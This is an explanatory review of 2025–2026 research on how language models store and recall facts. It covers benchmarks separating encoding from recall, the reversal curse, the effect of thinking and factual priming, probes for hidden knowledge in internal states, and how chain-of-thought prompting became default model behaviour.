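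| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Not recalled even with thinking | Direct recall as a share of encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 69 |
| Gemma3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47 |
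| Gemma3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37 |
| Gemma3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24 |
| Gemma3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6 |

Calderon and colleagues report that the strongest models, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, encode 95% to 98% of facts. The share of facts that they encode but can't recall without thinking is 25.8% for Gemini-3-Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. With thinking, the share falls to 11% and 12%.

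If thinking is off by default, turning it on adds about 15 points for Gemini-3-Pro and 22 for GPT-5. These figures are slightly too high because they count every fact a model recalls in either mode, and thinking sometimes makes a model miss a fact that it recalled without thinking.

The researchers also conclude that scale improves storage more than recall. In the Gemma3 family, the share of facts that the model encodes but can't recall even with thinking rises from 13% at 1 billion parameters to 33% at 12 billion, and is 32% at 27 billion. But that share can rise simply because larger models encode more facts, and recall improves with size too. The 1B model directly recalls 6% of the facts it encodes, while the 27B model recalls 47%.

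### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed 20% of pages with facts from the most-viewed 20%. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed errors on rare facts to missing knowledge, but for the strongest models, most of these errors now seem to come from failed recall.

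Rarity still affects storage. Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode 5.5% of rare facts and 0.5% of popular ones, so rare facts were 11 times as likely to be missing. Among the facts it had encoded, it was only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall a rare fact as a popular one. Recall failures account for more of the errors because they are more common for facts of every kind. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appeared in training.

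*ShadowBench* (2026) tested recall in newer models by hiding the name of the person or thing that each question is about. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had their largest drops, of 20.6% and 16.7%, on the least-known group of entertainment entities. This fits the idea that access to rare facts depends on the right cue. But without the name, a model first has to work out who or what the question is about, so the drops don't separate failures of recall from failures of identification.

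Models that learn "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, a pattern known as the *reversal curse*. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions. When the models chose from four options instead, nine did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions and only fail to recall it in one.

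Multiple choice is weak evidence for that, because a model can also get the answer right in other ways, such as by eliminating options. One of their reverse questions asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue, and a reader can rule out Friends Again from the question alone.

Recognition may also need less learning than recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, one of which was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they learned to produce it. For a time they judged well above chance but produced almost no correct answers, and further training usually closed this gap. When the researchers then trained the models on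 unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

A model that picks the right band from a list may have a weak trace of the fact, which more exposure would strengthen. If so, the difference between "not stored" and "stored but inaccessible" is one of degree. Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer to an old question. The models then produced only the new answer but accepted both when asked to judge them, so recognising an answer doesn't show that a model would produce it.

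### From completing the passage to having the fact

The claim that models store nearly everything on the benchmark but recall much less depends partly on the rules for passing. For example, a hypothetical model with an 80% chance of answering each prompt correctly, with or without the passage, would pass any one prompt 94% of the time. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 99.7% of the time, but all four questions only 79% of the time. The test would show a 20-point recall problem even though the model recalls facts equally well in every condition.

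The strongest models do not behave like the imaginary model on the encoding tasks. When Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, so that every countable answer had to be correct, these models still encoded nearly all the facts. The imaginary model would have met that standard on at least one encoding task only 31% of the time. The real models evidently complete the passages very consistently, and the "at least one" rule adds little to the number of facts counted as encoded.

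The requirement to pass all four questions matters more. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it encoded, but all four questions for only 65%. About half of the remaining 35% were facts where it failed only in the reverse direction. Both encoding tasks run in the direct direction, so a model that can get from Oasis to the Boardwalk, but not from the Boardwalk to Oasis, is counted as having encoded the fact but being unable to recall it. If the definition covered only direct questions, the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 couldn't recall without thinking would fall from 35% to 17%. That is still a sizeable gap, and it is the better estimate of what the passage adds.

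To check whether this one-way test had biased the comparison, Calderon and colleagues repeated it without limiting it to encoded facts, and reverse questions were still harder. This is evidence that the gap between directions is real, but it can't show that a model has stored the reverse link.

A model might also guess the missing words from the passage. The prompt used to select the facts is meant to prevent this. For example, it rules out "South Africa" as the ending of a sentence that places an airline in Johannesburg, since a reader can guess it without having heard of the airline. But the prompt also requires the passage to point strongly to a single answer, which can make the answer easier to guess. It rates "tennis player" as an excellent choice after "Liam Tarquin Broady is a British professional", though a model could get that right with some luck.

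Such guesses would inflate the share of facts that seem stored but not recalled, because a model that guesses from the passage and then fails without it looks exactly like one that has lost access to a stored fact. If 5% of the benchmark's facts were guessable in this way and Gemini-3-Pro had stored none of them, they would make up about a fifth of the 25.8% that it seems to have stored but doesn't recall directly. Gemma3 1B, the smallest model, completed the passage for 14% of facts but knew only 1%. Some of that difference may be guessing, and larger models guess better. Running the same test on passages about events after a model's training data ends would help measure the guessing rate.

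In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested for recall failures with a much smaller cue. They gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. To avoid giving the whole answer away, they counted only answers of at least two tokens. On three English question sets, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random token lowered accuracy in every model. A plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy in checks on Llama-3.1.

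A correct first token gives away some information about the answer. The cue helped more when the token was longer, and helped little in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. Sok and colleagues therefore call these errors *cue-recoverable* and don't assume that the model had stored the answer. They found stronger evidence of stored knowledge by comparing right and wrong starts that the model had rated equally likely and that suited the same type of answer. The models continued the right starts more confidently, which suggests that they had stored something about the answer beyond what the cue gave away. The models could also correct most of the cue-recoverable errors by thinking, without any cue.

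That last test also applies to WikiProfile. When Gemini-3-Pro passes all four questions with thinking, it has no passage to guess from and no search engine, so the answer must come from its parameters, either as a stored fact or as an inference from other stored facts. This covers 14.9% of all facts. For the 10.9% that it never recalls, the only evidence of storage is that it can complete the passage. Flawed questions may account for some of these, since one bad question out of four is enough to make the model fail on a fact. Calderon and colleagues examined 237 facts on which four leading models all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as low quality. Some researchers look for stored facts more directly by reading a model's internal states, and use the term *hidden knowledge* for what they find there but not in the model's answers.

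The encoding rates also hold only for Wikipedia, and mostly for the opening summaries of its pages. Developers are likely to prioritize Wikipedia in training, and the researchers chose facts that even small models might have stored. They also discarded any fact whose question had more than one correct answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) covers some of the omitted material, with 1,094 questions about little-known matters that have several documented answers. The best open model with over a trillion parameters gave all the documented answers for 52% of the questions, and models under 10 billion parameters averaged 5%. Nobody has measured how much of that shortfall comes from missing facts and how much from failed recall, so the figure of 95% to 98% can't be assumed to apply to such material.

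### Why phrasing seems both to matter and not to matter

Calderon and colleagues report that phrasing is not a factor in their results, while Faghih and colleagues found that whether a model answers correctly often depends on how the question is worded. These findings can both be true because the studies address different questions.

Calderon and colleagues compared models' overall success rates on wordings close to the source and on conversational wordings. They ran 104 tests, one for each of four pairs of question types on 13 models with and without thinking, and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. But equal overall rates can hide differences on individual facts. If a model passed 200 facts only in the source-like wording and another 200 only in the conversational one, the two rates would be equal, even though the result would depend on the wording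 for 400 of the 2,150 facts, or 19%.

Faghih and colleagues measured gains and losses that mostly cancelled in the same way. The null result on WikiProfile means that neither style of wording is clearly better overall, but it doesn't show that a model will still recall a given fact when the wording changes.

The correction for multiple tests was also strict. A difference with no others to support it would need a p-value of about 0.00009 to count as significant. At a success rate near 75%, the two styles would have to differ by about 5 percentage points to reach that threshold, unless the test compares results fact by fact.

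*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) asked models 30 paraphrases of each question and separated the errors that at least one paraphrase corrected from those that none did. In both groups, the paraphrases added almost no information about the answer on average, so when rewording helped, it was probably not because the new wording gave the answer away.

WikiProfile counts a fact as not known if a model recalls it in only one of the two wordings, so some of the recall failures may be the instability that Faghih and colleagues measured. The two sets of results also vary similarly across models. In Faghih and colleagues' data, the gap between the latent and reliable shares tends to be widest for models of middling accuracy and narrower for the strongest. On WikiProfile, recall failures are most common in the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma3 and least common in Gemini-3-Pro. Weak models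 have fewer recall failures because they have stored few facts, and strong models have fewer because they can recall most of what they have stored.

### Why thinking helps with one-step facts

In models that learned to think during post-training, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It is less clear why thinking should help a model remember where Oasis first played than why it helps with a maths problem, where each step depends on the one before. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini-3-Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between the two from 9 points to 2.

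Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. One is that thinking could make the answers more varied, so that at least one of the eight is more likely to be right by chance. But variety alone would not make a model right more consistently, as thinking did for the models trained to do it. Gemma3, which thought only because it was prompted to, became more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to get nearly all of them right, as one would expect if thinking had mainly added variety.

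The second explanation is that the model infers the fact from other facts, and the third is that thinking helps it reach a fact it has stored. The researchers prefer the third, because thinking recovered a much smaller share of the facts that a model hadn't encoded than of those it had. They give the smaller share as 5% to 15% in one place and 5% to 20% in another, and the full results support the wider range. But Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts, which is a small sample. A model that lacks an obscure fact probably lacks the related facts it would need to infer it, so inference could explain the difference too. A model can also use inference to answer a simple question, as in the chain from Oasis to Manchester to the Boardwalk.

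In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested how thinking aids recall in three models whose thinking can be switched on or off. They used two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, drew 100 answers per question, and measured *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Thinking raised pass@k at every k, and in some cases nearly doubled it. So thinking brought up correct answers that the models had rarely or never given without it, rather than only making likely answers more likely. Questions labelled as needing several steps didn't clearly benefit more than simple ones, although there were few multi-step questions.

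#### Extra computation

A model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it starts to answer. Every token of thinking adds another pass through those layers. To test whether the extra computation alone helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

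Real thinking reached 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions, so the filler produced most of the gain on a single attempt. Part of that gain may come from switching the model into its thinking mode, but the long filler beat a single "Let me think." in the same mode, so the extra length also helped. Over many attempts, the filler did much worse than real thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined.

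In one case, Gekhman and colleagues asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 without thinking. When it was allowed to think, it restated the question, planned a web search it couldn't run, and then correctly answered 2018. It also answered 2018 when given the long filler, but got the date wrong when given the single sentence.

#### Related facts

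The content of the thinking matters as well. It often listed facts related to the question and rarely contained a derivation. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with thinking switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of the same length. When they put the facts in place of the thinking, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as it did with full thinking. They call this *factual priming*.

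When asked to name the 10th king of Nepal without thinking, the model gave a wrong name. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. It answered Birendra again when given only the facts extracted from that list, with the fact identifying the 10th king removed. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the 7th king. The model had produced the list itself, so the extracted facts added no outside knowledge. But continuing an ordered list is close to inference, and the example shows how hard it is to separate inference from recall.

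The extracted facts might also contain traces of an answer the model had already found. To check this, the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank, but the remaining facts still helped clearly more than the filler.

Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained one model to write linking facts for a second model, which they left unchanged. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions rose from 24.4% to 31.3%. This is consistent with priming, but the gain may not come from recall alone, because both models also received retrieved facts about the question and the first had trained on questions of the same kind.

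#### Invented facts

The facts a model primes itself with while thinking can also lead it to a wrong answer if they are false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check each of these facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the checked facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions may produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The accuracy gap between attempts with true facts and those with false ones became much smaller but didn't disappear. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. If the lines pass near the origin, a question answered correctly half the time after true facts would be answered correctly about 42% of the time after a false one. This doesn't prove that the false fact caused the error,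 since an unlucky start to the attempt could cause both. Choosing only attempts whose facts were all true raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%, but this required a search engine to check the facts.

Longer thinking does not reliably add to these gains. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions and found that more thinking didn't consistently raise accuracy or reduce false answers for most of them. GPT-5 mini gave more false answers when it thought for longer, largely because it attempted questions it would otherwise have declined. The study compared longer thinking with shorter thinking, whereas Calderon and Gekhman and their colleagues compared thinking with no thinking at all. The filler experiment is consistent with both results, because the first couple of thousand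 tokens helped and the later ones did not.

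## Information readable inside a model but missing from its answers

The evidence so far about what a model has stored comes from the text it produces. With an open model, researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes to produce that text. These numbers often separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's replies do, but researchers disagree about what this implies for the model's abilities.

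### Probabilities and prompted judgments

Hu and Levy compared probabilities with prompting for whole sentences as well as single words, using pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In the direct test, they checked whether the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the prompted test, they asked the model whether one of the sentences was good English and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The prompt adds a task, because the model has to answer a question about the sentence.

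Asking the model usually gave worse results here too, but the drop was smaller when the prompt showed both sentences and asked which was better, at least among models that scored above chance. A bias towards answering "Yes" could explain this, since it would distort judgments of single sentences but not a choice between sentence 1 and sentence 2.

Hu and Levy suggest that if language models have anything like Chomsky's competence, it lies in the probabilities they assign to sentences, and that their replies to prompts are performance. But Hu and Levy's prompts contained no worked examples, and they concede that examples might bring the replies closer to the probabilities.

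### Hidden knowledge

For facts, the probability of a sentence is a poorer guide, because a false answer may be more probable than a true one just because its words are common. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge by how well a score ranks possible answers. For one question, they compare every correct answer with every incorrect one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

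An *external* score uses only the model's output probabilities. An *internal* score can also use its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if at least one internal score has a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

For one question, Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table ranks six candidate answers by three scores, with the correct answers in bold.

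| Rank | Probability of generating the answer | Probability of judging it correct when shown it | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BMW | BMW Group, tied with **Volvo Buses** | **Volvo Buses** |
| 2 | **Volvo** | (tie) | **Volvo** |
| 3 | BMW Group | BMW | BMW Group |
| 4 | Stellantis | **Volvo** | BMW engines |
| 5 | BMW engines | BMW engines | BMW |
| 6 | **Volvo Buses** | Stellantis | Stellantis |
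| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. Ranked by generation probability, "Volvo" beats three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but it gives "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% chance of being correct and "Volvo" only 8.0%, just above "BMW Group" at 6.5%. Both correct answers share a word with the question, and we can't tell from one example whether the probe relied on that.

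The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, where guessing rarely works. The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all small open models from 2024. For each question, the researchers drew 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and had another language model grade them for correctness. They also added the reference answer from the database if the model hadn't produced it.

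The probe ranked answers better than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average relative advantage was 40%, equivalent to an internal K of 0.7 against an external K of 0.5. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, which was fairly good at judging answers it was shown.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. Choosing the sample the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the reference answers to the candidates would have raised it to 32.0%.

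The definition requires the probe to beat every external score, but Gekhman and colleagues could test only three. The gap might shrink with a better prompt for judging answers, which would count as another external score, or grow with a better probe. The 40% figure therefore depends on the probe and external scores they used, as well as on the models.

### A trained probe against a prompted model

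In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a task about software tools. They labeled each user request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, as booking a flight does. For example, "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs outside information but no processing, and changes nothing.

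The probes read the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before it answered. After training on 1,600 labelled requests, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right for 94.02% of 920 test requests. When the researchers gave the same model the definitions and four worked examples, it got all three right for 68.04%. Across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes were more accurate than the models' answers by 25 to 38 percentage points.

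This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on 1,600 examples, while the prompt contained only four. Three yes-or-no labels make eight combinations, so the prompt couldn't include an example of each. Choo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the text of the requests, with no access to the tested models, and these reached 83% to 86%. For Llama, training on labelled text could therefore account for 18 of the 26 points. The hidden states added 8 points over the best text classifier.

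The probes had a larger advantage over the text classifiers when the wording was misleading. For example, one request states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to check live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. On 220 such requests, the probes got all three labels right for 58% to 62%, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. The hidden states evidently contain more than surface cues, though the probes are less dependable than the 94% suggests.

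The evidence for larger models is less direct. Sok and colleagues' first-token cue corrected between 40% and 50% of errors even in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but the cue reveals part of the answer, and the study did not use a probe.

### From a probe's success to a model's ability

A probe can read the right answer from a model's internal states. Those who see this as evidence of a hidden ability infer that the model has the information, and therefore that it could use it in an answer. Critics question what the probe has learned, whether the information is really missing from the output, and whether the model can use it.

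#### What the probe has learned

A probe can learn the task from its own training, as it probably did in part for the tool labels. This is less of a concern in the factual study, because Gekhman and colleagues kept the training facts separate from the test facts. The probe couldn't have learned from its training who makes the Volvo B58, so the information it used to rank "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" had to come from the model or from some cue in the answers.

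The training data may have contained such a cue. For the correct answers, the researchers used only those that matched the database's wording. They sampled the wrong answers at a high temperature, which tends to produce odd text. The probe may have partly learned what a database entry looks like, and the reference answers it later ranked first were database entries. Another possible cue, an answer's probability, would have had the opposite effect. The correct answers in training were the ones the model gave by default, so a probe that had merely learned to favour probable answers would have ranked the never-generated ones low.

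*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how much cues in the visible text can matter. In one experiment, models wrote conclusions to logical arguments. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted whether a conclusion was correct with an *AUC* of at least 0.947, while probes on the model's hidden states reached at most 0.837. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader could see in the text.

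A probe might also detect how hard a question is, which has little to do with what a particular model knows. To test this, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another's. If Llama's states predict Qwen's successes as well as Qwen's own do, the probe is probably detecting something about the question.

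On the full test sets, another model's states did as well as the model's own for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three on maths. But models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, as they did for about 80% of the factual ones. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on facts and none on maths. They report the same overall trends with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

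So the states hold a little information specific to the model, at least for facts. This control doesn't directly test the 40% gap, because K compares answers to the same question and so holds difficulty constant. A sign that a model will get a question right is also weaker evidence than a correct ranking of its possible answers.

#### Where the information gets lost

Information that a probe finds may also be present in the model's output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 600 valid and 600 invalid conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

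The researchers then looked at the *margin*, the model's raw score for "YES" minus its raw score for "NO". When forced to choose between the two words, the model answers "YES" whenever the margin is above zero. The margin alone had an AUC of 0.887, so it tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. But it was above zero for every conclusion, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations. Moving the cut-off from zero to the median margin raised accuracy to 81.0%. Choosing this cut-off required no training, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

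Prompting had nearly the same effect. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 81.4% correctly. The average margin fell almost to zero, while the model ranked the conclusions in largely the same order. When the researchers let it reason before answering, accuracy rose to 90.2%, close to the probe's 89.8%. However, the model may have worked out the answer afresh while reasoning, rather than expressed a verdict that was already there.

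Further checks suggest that the probe had detected a real judgment of validity. Part of its success came from how plausible a conclusion sounded, since a probe still had an AUC of 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises. But when an invalid conclusion differed from the valid one only in who did what to whom, removing the premises cut the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592, so the probe must have used a signal that depended on the premises.

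In a second task, the model had to judge where an ant ended up after a series of moves on a grid. With four to six moves, the hidden states and the output both held almost no readable information about the answer, which shows that probes don't always find a signal. With two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin only 0.587, so the hidden states held information that a better cut-off on the margin couldn't recover.

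Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. In their logic task, the probe's lead over the margin was only 0.076 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.008 for the 8-billion one. This conclusion doesn't carry over easily to the factual study by Gekhman and colleagues. A general bias towards one reply can't lower K, because it doesn't change how a score ranks the answers to a question. Their external scores also included the probability of judging an answer correct, and the probe still outperformed them by 14% to 57%. The tasks differ too, since a logic problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a question about a record label depends on what the model has stored.

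#### Whether the model can use it

A model computes its hidden states from the prompt, so if the prompt contains enough information to solve a logic problem, a powerful enough classifier could find the answer in the hidden states, or in the text itself, by solving the problem. Researchers therefore mostly use linear probes, which can only weight the numbers in a hidden state and add them up. This keeps the probe from solving much of the problem itself, but it doesn't show that the model's later layers use the same information. Villuri and colleagues say their own probes show only a correlation, and note that specialists in probing already warn against equating information a probe can read with information the model uses.

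To find out whether a piece of information affects the answer, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Choo and colleagues didn't do this, and they concede that their results don't show that models use the probed information when they select a tool. Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off applied to the model's outputs, but didn't alter its hidden states.

### Recall that depends on context

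Calderon and colleagues offer another explanation for hidden knowledge. They suggest that a fact may seem hidden because recall depends on context. For example, a model can supply a fact when completing a Wikipedia passage but fail to give it when asked directly.

The factual probe fits this account because it reads the model's states after the researchers have written a candidate answer below the question. For the Volvo question, the text already contained "Volvo Buses". The result shows that the model's states distinguish the right answer once it is in the text, which is closer to recognition than to recall. When the model has only the question, its states may contain nothing about Volvo Buses.

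*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) supports the proposal with an intervention in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers took a hidden state that a model had produced while answering one request and inserted it while the model was processing another. This could restore a fact that the model had failed to retrieve. In Pythia-410M, accuracy was 96.3% when the inserted state came from a request about the same fact and 95.1% when it came from a request about a different fact. States from questions about currencies and populations worked nearly as well. A state from a request about another fact can't have contained the missing answer, so it must have supplied a context in which the model could retrieve that answer.

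At the model's input layer, inserting the state was equivalent to replacing the last token of the request, which a user could do by rewording the prompt. Deeper in the model, the state also had to carry an entity, such as a person or place, to be useful. At the sixth layer, a state without an entity restored 2% of answers, while states with one restored 70% to 78%. This is causal evidence that context can block recall of a stored fact, but it comes from models far smaller than the ones people normally use.

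### What a prompt can reach

Reading a model's internal states is one way to access the information in them, but someone who can only write prompts can't do this. Hidden information counts as accessible by prompting only if a user who doesn't know the answer can choose a prompt that brings it out.

Prompting Qwen3 0.6B with four worked examples recovered most of the verdict information that the probe had read. For the tool labels, a single prompt with four examples failed. Choo and colleagues say that other prompts or further training might succeed, so the 26-point gap for Llama doesn't establish a limit on what prompting can do.

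The answers that the factual probe ranked first but the model never generated are a harder case. The 1,000 samples for each question all used one wording, with an instruction to give only the answer, so they show what repeated sampling misses but don't test rewording or thinking. In later experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, thinking did bring up such answers in other models, so this model may be able to produce some of them too.

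When Sok and colleagues searched over possible first characters without using the answer key, accuracy rose little, because the models still ranked their own wrong starts above the correct ones. A user who already suspects the right answer can put it in the prompt and ask the model to judge it, but other users have no way to get the never-generated answers until some prompt is shown to produce them.

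## Reasoning that appears only when requested

Asking a model to reason is the best-known prompting method that can elicit a correct answer the user doesn't already know. In 2022, adding a one-sentence request to reason more than quadrupled a model's score on arithmetic problems. With recent models, such a request usually adds a point or two, because developers have trained them to reason without being asked.

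### The gap in 2022

*Chain-of-thought prompting* gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Suppose a shop has three boxes of 12 eggs and seven eggs break. A model that answers directly writes "29", while one that reasons first writes "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 7 = 29". As in the car wash example, the rest of the answer builds on what the model has already written.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked solutions into the prompt of PaLM 540B, a large Google model. This was enough for the model to get the best result then known on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, beating a fine-tuned GPT-3 model that used a separate answer checker.

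Worked solutions in a prompt might teach a model how to do the task. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) left them out and added only the sentence "Let's think step by step". The accuracy of OpenAI's InstructGPT rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The added sentence doesn't explain how to do arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to carry out the steps.

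The size of the gap depended on the wording of the prompt. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reports that the same model reached only 57.5% on MultiArith with "Let's think", and 82.0% with a longer sentence that an automatic search found. The gap was therefore 40, 61 or 64 points, depending on the phrase.

### Which tasks gained

These early successes were mostly in arithmetic and puzzles. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested how far they extend. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers. Across 1,218 comparisons, the average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, average accuracy was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without.

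The researchers' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Asking for reasoning raised GSM8K scores by as much as 66.9 points, but it brought little or no gain on commonsense questions, such as where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. This is good evidence about the source of the gain, but it is less useful for deciding when to ask for reasoning, because a user can't see the output in advance.

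Sprague and colleagues also split problem-solving into writing the problem as equations or a program and then carrying out the calculation. Writing out steps helped mainly with the calculation, so asking for reasoning on these tasks partly makes up for the lack of a calculator. A conventional solver program did the calculation even better.

The comparison gives reasoning an advantage, because a model that writes out steps uses more computation. Sprague and colleagues concede that a fairer test would give the direct condition a similar amount, for instance by combining answers to several prompts. Models such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already reasoned through maths problems by default, so in the direct condition the researchers told them to answer immediately. Someone who simply asked the question, without that instruction, would have found a smaller gap.

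### How the request became the default

Developers changed the default through post-training. They trained models on worked solutions, and later used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. In the version that Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, use, the model makes several attempts at a question. Each attempt k earns a reward r_k for its final answer, and the training signal is

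A_k = r_k − the average reward of the group.

If two of eight attempts are right and score 1 each, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives the right attempts a signal of 0.75, which makes similar text more probable, and the wrong ones a signal of −0.25, which makes similar text less probable. On maths problems, attempts that work through the steps are right more often, so a model trained this way learns to write out steps even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

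*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the 2022 prompt "Let's think step by step" still improves accuracy. It tested three 2024 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on about 1,300 GSM8K problems. The prompt raised the accuracy of Mathstral, a maths specialist, from 83.8% to 86.1%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 88.6% to 90.9%. Llama-3.1-8B, which had no special training in reasoning, improved from 67.3% to 81.4%.

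One of their examples shows why Llama gained more than Mathstral. The problem mixes two fruit drinks and asks how much water is left after a litre has spilled. Given only the problem, Mathstral worked through it and reached the right answer, 15 litres. Llama started with "16 liters", calculated 15 partway through its explanation, subtracted the spilled litre a second time, and ended by repeating its first answer. The researchers picked this problem to show the difference, and Llama often does reason properly unprompted. When it doesn't, the added sentence makes it write the steps before the answer, so they can affect the answer.

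Part of the decline since 2022 is a ceiling effect, because a model that already gets 88.6% right can't gain 30 points. The sentence removed 34% of InstructGPT's errors on GSM8K, 14% of Mathstral's, 20% of Qwen's and 43% of Llama's. By this measure, it helped Llama, the general-purpose model, at least as much as it had helped InstructGPT.

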